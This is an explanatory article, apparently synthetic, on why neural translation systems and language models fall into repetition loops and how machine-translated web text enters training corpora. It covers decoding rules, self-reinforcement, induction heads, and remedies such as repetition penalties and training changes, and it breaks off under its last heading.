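# Repetition loops in neural machine translation and machine-translated text in web training data

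## What are repetition loops, and how does machine-translated text reach training data?

A repetition loop is output in which a model produces the same word, phrase or sentence again and again without a reason in the input. Both translation systems and language models produce such loops. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) gives an example from ALMA-7B-R, a language model with extra training for translation. The input was an English news sentence announcing that answer keys would be available on an application portal by February 21, 2024. The model produced 答案答案答案答案 and so on, repeating the Chinese word for "answer". That word belongs in the translation once, but the output left out the portal, the date and the statement that anything would be available. After further training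 on pairs of good and bad translations, the same model produced an ordinary sentence that included the date.

Researchers call a translation a hallucination when its content is disconnected from the source text. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) define an oscillatory hallucination as an inadequate translation with erroneous repetitions of words and phrases. The repeated unit can be longer than a word, and the result can look almost like prose. In an example from *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, by Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), a small system translated a German sentence about a firm's output reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 as a sentence about the United States in which "has been in" occurs three times. That phrase is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens (here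 n is 3). The paper contrasts oscillatory hallucinations with detached ones, which are fluent but unrelated to the source. In one, a German remark about rigorous controls was translated as a line beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

Repetition loops are a problem for more than the person who asked for the translation, because people publish machine translations on websites, crawlers copy the websites, and developers train new models on the copies. Most of the machine output that reaches training data this way contains no loops, so it helps to know how a model writes before asking what ends up in a corpus.

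### How a model writes, one token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given everything that came before. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

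A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Generation stops when the rule picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. In a true loop, the rule never picks the end token, so the output continues until it reaches the limit. In Tang and colleagues' data, hallucinated translations, many of them loops, averaged 839 characters, compared with 150 for the rest, though the source sentences were about equally long.

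The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It is fast, but it can discard good sequences early, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Suppose "The" has probability 0.5 as a first token and "A" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "The" has probability 0.3 and the best after "A" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.15, when one of 0.36 was available. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial outputs at each step and returning the one with the highest score at the end. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam of one, as Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza point out in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Beams of three to five usually give better translations than greedy decoding, but very wide beams make them worse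 again.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Before the draw, a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution. A temperature near zero reproduces greedy decoding, and high values make unlikely tokens more common. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling restricts it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after seeing the alternatives fail on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a beam width of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and unrestricted sampling became incoherent.

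Translation systems still use beam search because the input largely fixes the output, which leaves less room to drift. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes beam search as excellent for translation and largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems. Language models also translate better with little randomness. When Qian and Scherrer compared 15 models in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 slightly improved nearly every language pair, and raising it to 1.5 clearly hurt all of them. Translation systems therefore tend to use decoding rules that favor the most probable output, which lead to repetition loops in open-ended writing.

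Neural machine translation (NMT), in which a neural network writes the target sentence token by token, mostly uses one of two designs. The traditional design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one per position, each reflecting the words on both sides of that position. The decoder writes the translation, using those vectors and the tokens already written to choose each new token. Meta's NLLB-200, which covers 202 languages, is a well-known example. The other design is a language model asked to translate, which has no separate encoder. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the instruction, the source and the translation as a single sequence that one large network extends. Tower+, built on Google's Gemma 2, is an example of this design.

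The designs are also trained on different data. An encoder-decoder system learns mainly from a parallel corpus, which contains sentences paired with their translations. A language model learns first from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly scraped from the web, and may see comparatively few sentence pairs later. In both designs, the next token depends partly on the model's earlier output. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable with each repetition, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

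### Loops, fluent translations and text with no original

A reader can spot a loop without knowing the source or target language. Newer systems still produce them. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work on commercial translation at Language Weaver, show a language model writing the Italian "aspetta" ("wait") over and over. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) records Google's translation service repeating a single character many times when translating a transcript of halting speech.

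Fluent machine translation is a different problem. Machine-translated text here means text from any translation system, including a language model asked to translate. It may be accurate and still carry translationese, the features of wording and grammar that distinguish translated text from text first written in that language. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) gives the example of "suffer night blindness", where a language model translated the verb literally as 遭受, which Chinese speakers do not normally use of an illness, instead of the natural 患上. The wording is unnatural, but it is not a hallucination. Fluent text can also contain errors that are hard to see. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, the English source sentence contains "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation adds the name North Korea, which is not in the source. Their automatic quality checker had been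 rating some translations with such additions as good when human annotators had marked them down.

The same language model can translate an article or write a new one, but only the translation has a source text that someone could find and compare it with. This difference matters for detection, but it blurs easily in practice because a publisher can have a model write an English post and then run it through a translator. Repetition loops can appear in both kinds of text.

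A repetition loop repeats text within one document, whereas a cookie notice or a copied news story may contain no internal repetition but occur a hundred thousand times across a corpus. Repetition filters address the first kind by discarding a document when too much of it consists of repeated lines or n-grams. Deduplication addresses the second by removing documents or passages that occur more than once in the collection, so document-level deduplication does not remove a looped page that exists in only one copy.

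### From a website to a new model

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examines sentences that appear in many languages at once. It calls the number of languages in which a sentence appears its multi-way parallelism. The sentences came from mostly low-quality articles on topics such as six tips for new boat owners. Publishers probably produced these articles cheaply in English, machine-translated them into many languages, and published every version to earn advertising revenue.

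Machine-translated text on the web could come from almost any translation system. Free machine translation has been online since late 1997. Google Translate was statistical when it launched in 2006, switched to neural networks in 2016 and now uses the company's Gemini models. Pages from all of these periods can still be online, and Thompson and colleagues expect much of the translated text to be very poor by current standards.

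The next step is collection by Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies web pages and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, each with more than two billion pages, although its home page lists three to five billion new pages a month. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages. The crawler obeys sites' opt-out instructions and prioritizes addresses close to the well-linked core of the web, so the boat article in its twentieth language may not be included. If it is, Common Crawl stores the raw page and a plain-text version. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

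From there, the article can enter training data in two ways. A developer can filter the plain text into a pretraining corpus such as Google's C4 or Hugging Face's FineWeb, or software can mine it for sentence pairs. To build the parallel corpus CCMatrix, researchers converted Common Crawl sentences in many languages into vectors that reflect meaning, then paired sentences whose vectors were close together. A decent machine translation of the boat article should be close to its English original, so this method wouldn't exclude it. A line reading "answer answer answer" should be further from its source. Mining therefore probably screens out some loops that would get through in a monolingual collection, where there is no source to compare with.

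The last step is training, and at least one study has linked crawled text to a model's faulty output. Guerreiro and colleagues noticed that M2M-100, a family of translation models trained on 7.5 billion web-crawled sentences, kept producing the same toxic phrases for unrelated inputs. In the Common Crawl data behind the training set, they found reference translations that matched those outputs exactly. The match doesn't show whether a machine wrote the reference translations, and the toxic phrases were not necessarily loops.

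To show the whole chain for loops, somebody would have to put numbers on each link. The count of looped pages in a finished corpus is roughly

$$L = T \times r \times u \times c \times s$$

where each share applies to the pages left by the step before:

- $T$ is the number of pages that site owners run through a translator.
- $r$ is the share of those pages that come out with a loop. Benchmarks of clean sentences may understate it, since Tang and colleagues found hallucination more likely with quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals, and web pages are full of these.
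- $u$ is the share that owners publish without repairing the loop.
- $c$ is the share that the crawler picks up.
- $s$ is the share that survives the filters.

Counting the surviving pages can't show how they affect a model. That requires an experiment in which two models differ only in whether their training data includes such pages, and their output is compared.

The same formula applies to fluent machine translation, with different values. In languages that machine translation handles well, nearly all translated pages have no loops, so their owners have little reason to withdraw them and a repetition filter has nothing to remove. Even if $T$ were the same for both, far more fluent translation than looped text would reach the corpus. A translator's measured loop rate is therefore weak evidence about what a corpus contains.

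### Why low-resource languages are most exposed

Machine translation is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Across the M2M-100 models, Guerreiro and colleagues measured average hallucination rates of 11% to 15% for pairs of English with a low-resource language, compared with 0.025% or less for high-resource ones. The median low-resource pair had a rate between 1% and 3%, so a few very bad pairs produced most of the hallucinations. Most of these hallucinations were not loops. Low-resource languages had a smaller share of oscillatory hallucinations (loops) than other languages and a larger share of detached ones, which are often fluent text about the wrong thing.

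M2M-100 dates from 2020 and better systems now exist, but the ordering still holds. Qian and Scherrer found that most language models performed worse on Arabic–Hebrew, English–Tamil and Khmer–English. Hirak and colleagues found that NLLB-200's translation quality rises with the amount of text a language has in Common Crawl.

Translation quality also depends on direction. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that current models can often interpret a poorly supported language but fail to generate it reliably. The paper's system translates with some success from about 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. The mid-sized M2M-100 model likewise hallucinated in 4.1% of translations out of English and 2.3% of those into it. Mass-produced web pages are mostly translated out of English, the weaker direction.

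The problem is also worse in languages with less human writing, where the same amount of machine-translated text makes up a larger share of the web. If publishers add 5,000 machine-translated pages to every language, those pages make up about 0.05% of the total in a language with ten million human-written pages, but half in a language with only 5,000. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine-translated text is a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. Developers can discard doubtful pages from an English corpus and still have plenty of text, but equally strict filtering in a small language may leave too little to train on.

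## Why does a model that has repeated itself keep repeating?

A model can enter a repetition loop without any software fault, because its output becomes part of its input. Once it has written a sentence twice, both copies are in the input to the next step, and a third copy is often the most probable continuation.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Holtzman and colleagues showed examples of this self-reinforcement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it across thousands of sentences in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model of 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia. When the model was given the opening of an article about a lunar crater, greedy decoding produced one ordinary sentence and then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands"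 over and over. In the Wikipedia text, about 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before.

To measure the feedback, they did not wait for the model to loop. They pasted a sentence into the input up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges", for instance, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tracked three quantities:

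- the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- the share of tokens that had become more probable than they were in the first copy
- the share that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice, which is what greedy decoding needs in order to repeat them

The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. After just one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens in each set were more probable. All three quantities then rose with almost every additional copy until they leveled off.

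Sentences that were probable to begin with looped most easily. The probability of the Wikipedia and book sentences rose faster than that of the random strings and leveled off at a high value within a few copies. Greedy decoding tends to produce sentences with a high starting probability, which makes its own output especially easy to repeat. The random strings also became more probable with repetition, even though they have no meaning, so the effect can't depend on the model treating the sentence as important or true.

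*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement from one small model trained on Wikipedia to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and to 200 copies. It reports log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The median log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. At those values, Llama-3.2-3B would leave the loop at about one token in 400, and Gemma-2-9B at about one in 66 million.

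These measurements describe the repetition but don't explain its cause. On that question, Chen and Wang cite Li and colleagues (2023), who traced it to the training data, and Fu and colleagues (2021), who analyzed it using Markov chains.

### Getting into a loop and getting out

How these probabilities turn into a loop depends on the decoding rule. In an invented example where each further copy of a sentence counts as a single choice, the chance of another copy is 0.30 after the first, 0.60 after the second, 0.80 after the third, and 0.95 after the fourth and every later one.

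Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats as soon as the repeated token is the most probable one. This is guaranteed once that token's probability exceeds one half. From then on the probability never falls, so greedy decoding never leaves the loop.

Sampling usually does leave. It reaches the fourth copy with probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about one time in seven. From there, the chance of writing exactly $m$ further copies and then stopping is $0.95^m \times 0.05$, which gives an average of

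$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

further copies, where $Q$ is the chance of one more copy. Had the chance stayed at 0.30, the average would have been less than half a copy. Most of the damage therefore comes from the few runs that get past the early copies.

A real copy consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. If every token in a 20-token sentence had log-odds of 6, the probability of another copy would be about 0.95, as in the example. At log-odds of 18, the average run would exceed three million copies. Real sentences have some tokens with lower log-odds, where sampling can end the loop sooner.

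Nucleus sampling can make a loop harder to escape because it discards the unlikely tokens that would end the loop. With the usual threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability is 0.9 or higher is the only candidate left. In the invented example, nucleus sampling would be stuck after the fourth copy, just as greedy decoding is. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. When they repeated sentences and hand-written snippets up to 200 times, a threshold of 0.9 left 71% to 100% of them locked through the last ten copies, depending on the model. Sampling from the full distribution left none locked. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability needed for locking, to about 0.82 if the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before truncation.

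Nucleus sampling still prevents most loops, because it makes them less likely to start. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in greedy output were duplicates, compared with 1.4% under nucleus sampling and 1.1% in human text. They suggest that sampled sentences reinforce themselves less because they are less probable to begin with, and that a random draw can break a repetition before it builds up.

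Removing the truncation doesn't help much by itself. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output, such as tables and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. Without truncation but at the same temperature of 0.6, 53 and 40 still did. Those outputs could have left the loop at any step, but the chance was too small to matter within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama's outputs then contained 47% of the requested list items instead of 66%.

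In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 continuations of Wikipedia text with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced only the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue. The share of looped texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. Many loops therefore depend on a choice between similarly likely tokens at one point in the text. This method can't be used in practice, because nobody can tell where a loop begins until the model has generated part of it.

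They also give a bound on the probability of a long loop:

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le R \times \rho^{\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the probability of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps a loop must last to count as long. Because $\rho$ is raised to the power $\ell$, a small change in $\rho$ can greatly change the result. With invented values, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 over 50 steps reduces $\rho^\ell$ from 0.61 to 0.08.

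### Which parts of the network do the copying

In most current language models, each layer consists mainly of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the neurons then process it at each position separately. Researchers have linked some heads and some neurons to repetition.

An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. If the current token is "love" and an earlier "love" was followed by "oranges", the head makes "oranges" more probable as the next token. This copying doesn't depend on meaning, which fits the result for random strings. Each repetition also gives the head another match, which may be why the probability keeps rising.

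Induction heads also help a model with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) summarizes work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that these heads appear abruptly early in training and that switching them off removed most in-context learning.

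Repetition neurons are feed-forward neurons that become more active when a text starts to repeat. To find them, Hiraoka and Inui (*Repetition Neurons*, 2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly two to three billion parameters. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and they treated the second appearance as the onset of repetition. In their version of the method, Doan and colleagues average each neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the onset, then rank the neurons by the increase.

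Doan and colleagues switched off both types of component in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 feed-forward neurons. To test in-context learning, they gave the model ten labeled examples and asked it to classify a new string as patterned (XHXH) or unpatterned (ZEWF), or to do the same with pairs of words. To test repetition, they switched the components off where loops began in 100 greedily generated texts.

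| Switched off | Recall on patterned inputs, in points | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | down 2 to 7 | reduced |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | down 38 to 68 | reduced by up to 40% |
| 31 induction heads (3% of all heads) | down 53 to 77 | sharply reduced |

Switching off the induction heads and the late neurons together lowered recall by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, while switching off equal numbers of random components changed little. These figures probably overstate the loss of ability. With the induction heads off, recall on unpatterned inputs rose by 3 to 38 points, so the model had partly shifted toward answering "no pattern" whatever the input. The evidence on repetition is also less specific to induction heads than the table suggests, because switching off random heads reduced loops somewhat, and switching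 off more than 3% of the induction heads brought some loops back.

Doan and colleagues conclude that the components form a cascade: induction heads detect a pattern, then activate repetition neurons that enforce it. The result of disabling both doesn't quite establish this. If the neurons depended entirely on the heads, disabling the neurons as well would have no further effect. The additional loss suggests either that the neurons receive some of their input by another route or that other heads partly compensated for the disabled ones.

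The middle-layer neurons look like the best target, since removing them reduced repetition with little harm to in-context learning. Doan and colleagues also tried this on 1,050 translations into English from Czech, German and Chinese. It lowered scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by at most 0.8 points, whereas removing the late neurons lowered them by between 3.6 and 12 points. They report fewer degenerate repetitions, but the share of distinct word pairs in the translations, which should rise when loops disappear, fell very slightly. The case for using this method in translation is therefore weak.

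Copying by induction heads may not be the only mechanism. Chen and Wang cite Yao and colleagues (2025) on internal features behind repetition, and Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who state in their title that distinct mechanisms sustain it.

Experiments on damaged models also suggest that a model must be coherent enough to continue a pattern before it can get stuck repeating a phrase. *ShortOPD* (2026) describes removing layers from a language model one after another. With up to 12 layers removed, the model stayed coherent and repetition rose steadily. Beyond about 13, the output became incoherent and the loops disappeared, even though the model was worse in every other way. Loops returned only when 35 or more layers were gone, as endless copies of a single token.

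### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which gives them more chances to fall into a loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test set called LoopBench from 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them. Larger versions looped somewhat less, on 56% at 14 billion parameters and 50% at 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025, each looped on about 5% with reasoning switched on. LoopBench problems cause loops unusually often. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, no model looped on more than 10%.

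Models of every type sometimes repeated strings of digits, but repeated statements came mostly from reasoning models. Repeated statements made up 45 of the 62 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary instruction-tuned models produced them on less than 3% of problems.

Statement loops usually began when the model had no solution but kept starting new attempts with words such as "But" and "Wait". Duan and colleagues grouped the model's internal states into 200 clusters and found that successive sentences cycled through the same few clusters before any wording repeated. When verbatim repetition started, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. A detector that monitored the internal states predicted 64% to 76% of loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens in advance, but also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

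In their account, a V-shaped attention pattern sustains the loop. The model attends mostly to the first tokens and the most recent ones, about the last 128. Once copies fill that recent stretch, most of what the model attends to is repetition, which makes further repetition more probable. The main analysis doesn't include switching the pattern off, so it doesn't show that the pattern sustains the loop. Any model that attends mainly to recent text will attend to copies when that text consists of copies, even if something else keeps the loop going.

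### Remedies as tests of the causes

If attention to recent copies keeps a loop going, removing those copies from the model's memory should end it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LoopGuard*. During generation, a model stores the results of its attention calculations for earlier tokens in a cache. Once a token's entry is deleted, the model can no longer attend to it. LoopGuard checks for falling variety in the output, rising compressibility and long runs of tokens predicted with near certainty. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of older text and some recent text.

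They tested LoopGuard on two models with one to two billion parameters, using greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. (Their test set, also called LoopBench, is unrelated to the one from Duan and colleagues.) LoopGuard reduced the share of outputs that looped until they reached the 2,500-token limit from between 93.5% and 100% to between 1.3% and 2.7%. It did so without changing the models' weights or the decoding rule, which is good evidence that the copies in the context keep a loop going.

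Most outputs needed three to five interventions from LoopGuard, so the same text kept falling back into repetition. The result is therefore not evidence that LoopGuard stops loops from starting. The headline rate also favors LoopGuard, because its triggers include two of the measures that define a loop in the scoring, with the same thresholds. LoopGuard appears to do little harm to accuracy, at least on one test of questions about long documents, where its F1 score was slightly higher (53.6) than the full cache's (50.5).

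A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, without changing the context. Whether this is enough to stop a loop depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. In the invented example, the odds of another copy are 19 to 1. A fixed penalty of 1 on the log-odds reduces them to 7 to 1, so the average run shrinks from 19 further copies to 7. If the penalty grows by 1 with each copy, the chance of another falls to about 26% after four.

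Chen and Wang found the same division in real models. In ten of the eleven models, 77% to 100% of the repeated snippets stayed locked under nucleus sampling with a fixed penalty of 1 for any token already present. When the penalty instead grew with each earlier use of the token anywhere in the text, none were locked by the end. This supports the view that repetition persists because it reinforces itself, since a remedy has to grow enough to exceed the model's rising preference for the copy.

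Penalties on single tokens also apply to words and symbols that a text needs to reuse. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a method built into several popular programs for running open models, penalizes a token only if it would extend an exact match with earlier text. With the default settings, the penalty for a match of $n$ tokens is $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$. For a ten-token match this is about 70, far more than the log-odds of 6 to 18 that Chen and Wang measured.

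*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DRY cut the share of steps that extended an earlier match of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A placebo that disturbed the scores just as often but ignored the matches left the share at 12.1%. The intervention therefore has to target the token that continues the copy, as one would expect if loops come from match-and-copy mechanisms such as induction heads.

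Studies have found different effects of DRY on mathematical accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues found that it left Llama-3-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost unchanged (92.0% correct, against 92.1% without DRY). An ordinary repetition penalty reduced the score to 88.4%, and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence reduced it to 81.2%. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered smaller models' scores by between 2.5 and 14.2 points on GSM8K and on a harder set of mathematics problems. They attribute the drop to the way mathematical derivations constantly reuse the same expressions, which DRY penalizes from three tokens on. The difference in model size could explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested this.

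DRY also misses some loops made of short lines. To protect formatting, its matches can't extend across newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so these loops never build up a long match and the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY in free generation, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without one of these symbols. They added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that ran to the limit fell from 150 under DRY alone to 0. With or without the second penalty, DRY also suppresses useful copying, as switching off induction heads does. When a user asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%.

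Penalties correct the model's probabilities after it computes them, while two training methods try to change the probabilities themselves. Unlikelihood training, introduced by Welleck and colleagues, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. DITTO, from *Learning to Break the Loop*, trains the model on inputs filled with copies of one sentence and pushes each token's probability toward half its value in the previous copy. If this worked perfectly on the invented example, the chance of another copy would go from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.075 instead of rising to 0.95. Half of the updates use these artificial loops and half use normal text.

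Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the methods with greedy decoding. In their results below, lower perplexity means better prediction of real text. MAUVE measures how closely the output resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, on tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
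| Unlikelihood, on tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The researchers then pasted repeated sentences into the trained models' input, as in the original measurement. The probability of another copy still rose with every repetition after unlikelihood training, but fell rapidly after DITTO. The stronger version of unlikelihood training produced the fewest repetitions in the table even though it left self-reinforcement in place. It probably stops the model from starting loops, but the resulting text usually had little to do with the prompt. DITTO removed self-reinforcement for whole sentences, but a fifth of the four-word sequences in its output were still duplicates. Self-reinforcement is therefore a much better explanation of why a sentence loop continues than of all the repetition in a model's output.

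**Compressed models.** Developers often prune a model, removing parts of it so that it needs less computing power to run, and then train it briefly to recover. Lee and colleagues found that this more than doubled looping. The rate rose from 5.9% to 12.4% or 15.4% under nucleus sampling, depending on what they removed, and from 26.6% to about 63% under greedy decoding. They argue that the pruned model gives some probability to tokens the original would have ruled out, which can start a loop, and loses the alternatives of nearly equal probability that would have let it leave.

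They designed a remedy for each stage. When the pruned model learns from the original, FOCUS gives more weight to tokens about which the original is confident. RePAIR trains the model to prefer a normal continuation over a looped one, using pairs that split where the loop starts. On a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, standard recovery training left 7.3% of outputs looped. RePAIR alone reduced this to 2.2%, FOCUS alone to 1.7%, and the combination to 0.6%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1.

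The roles of the two methods overlap more than the design suggests. When Lee and colleagues repeated a sentence ten times in the input, FOCUS also slowed the rise in the probability of staying in the loop, although its main purpose was to prevent entry. Reducing loops didn't always improve the text. A language model acting as judge preferred FOCUS to standard recovery training in 40.1% of comparisons and preferred standard training in another 40.1%. DITTO, which acts only on self-reinforcement, reduced looping less than either method here, from 7.3% to 5.3%. On a pruned Llama-2-13B, where standard training had already brought the rate down to 1.1%, DITTO didn't reduce it at all.

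## Why do translation systems repeat themselves, and how often?

A translation system should loop less than a model that continues a story, because the source sentence influences every token and comes to an end. Once the system has translated the last word, the end token should be the most probable choice. Loops start when the source loses its influence on the output, and self-reinforcement can then keep them going, as it does in open-ended writing.

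### Losing track of the source

Older statistical systems kept a record of which source words they had translated. For a four-word sentence, the record started as {0, 0, 0, 0}. After the system translated the second and third words, the record became {0, 1, 1, 0}, and the system could not translate those words again. The system stopped when the record reached {1, 1, 1, 1}.

Earlier statistical systems kept a record of which source words they had translated, but neural systems dropped it. At each step, an attention mechanism gives every source word a weight, and the next target word depends mostly on the source words with high weights. Nothing prevents a word from getting a high weight twice. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about airports that were forced to close. The system translated *guānbì* ("close")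 twice and left out *bèipò* ("were forced to"). The paper calls the first error over-translation and the second under-translation.

Over-translation is a milder fault than an oscillatory hallucination. A reader of the airport sentence still learns that airports closed, but the repeated phrase in the pizza example from Raunak and colleagues corresponds to nothing in the German source, so it conveys nothing about pizza production.

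Tu and colleagues restored the record in a softer form, which they call coverage. In the simplest version, the coverage of source word $j$ after $i$ steps is

$$C_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\Phi_j} \sum_{k=1}^{i} \alpha_{k,j}$$

where $\alpha_{k,j}$ is the attention weight of that word at step $k$, and $\Phi_j$ is the number of target words it should produce. Ideally $\Phi_j$ would be 1 for the Chinese word for "airports" and 3 for *bèipò*. If a word with $\Phi_j = 1$ has had weights of 0.7 and 0.2 so far, its coverage is 0.9. The attention mechanism takes this number as an extra input and can learn to move on to other words, though no rule forces it to.

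They trained the system on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, and two people judged its translations of 200 sentences. Without coverage, it over-translated 4.5% of source words and omitted 25.0%. The best version of coverage, which stores ten numbers per word instead of one, reduced these to 2.7% and 16.7%. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 28.3 to 30.1. Losing track of the source therefore explains a good part of over-translation, but more than half remained.

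One reason may be that attention weights are a poor record of what the system has translated. Tu and colleagues point out that the encoder's vector for a word also contains information about its neighbors, so the system may give a word a high weight without translating it. When they trained the weights to add up to the expected number of target words, translation quality fell.

Other researchers tried variants of the idea. *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) gives each source word a learned coverage vector and updates it during translation. But these methods need a single table of attention weights between source and target. The Transformer, the design behind most current systems, has many such tables, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that coverage methods are not easy to apply to it.

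### When the output outweighs the source

A system can also give the source too little weight overall. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each new token depends on the source and how much on the translation so far. Their method starts with the model's score for its preferred next token and traces it back through the network, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs without losing any of it. The two shares at step $t$ therefore always add up to one:

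$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

The source share is 1 at the first token, because there is no earlier output yet. In a Transformer trained on a million English–French sentence pairs, the share then fell as the translation grew. It dropped sharply at the end token, so whether the translation stops depends unusually heavily on the model's own output. That could make loops harder to end, since repetitive output doesn't resemble a finished sentence. Voita and colleagues didn't test looped output, so this is only a guess.

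When they replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated French sentence, the source share fell at every later position, even if the wrong start was only one token long. The source share was higher when the preceding text came from the model's own translations than when it came from human translations, perhaps because machine translations are simpler. A single bad token may therefore weaken the influence of the source, although ordinary machine output doesn't.

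The usual explanation is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word after a correct beginning, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Voita and colleagues tested two changes that should reduce this bias. One was minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the model generates, and the other was replacing 10% of the target words in the training data with random ones. Both raised the source share. More training data also raised it, which fits the high hallucination rates in low-resource languages.

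### Unfamiliar and altered input

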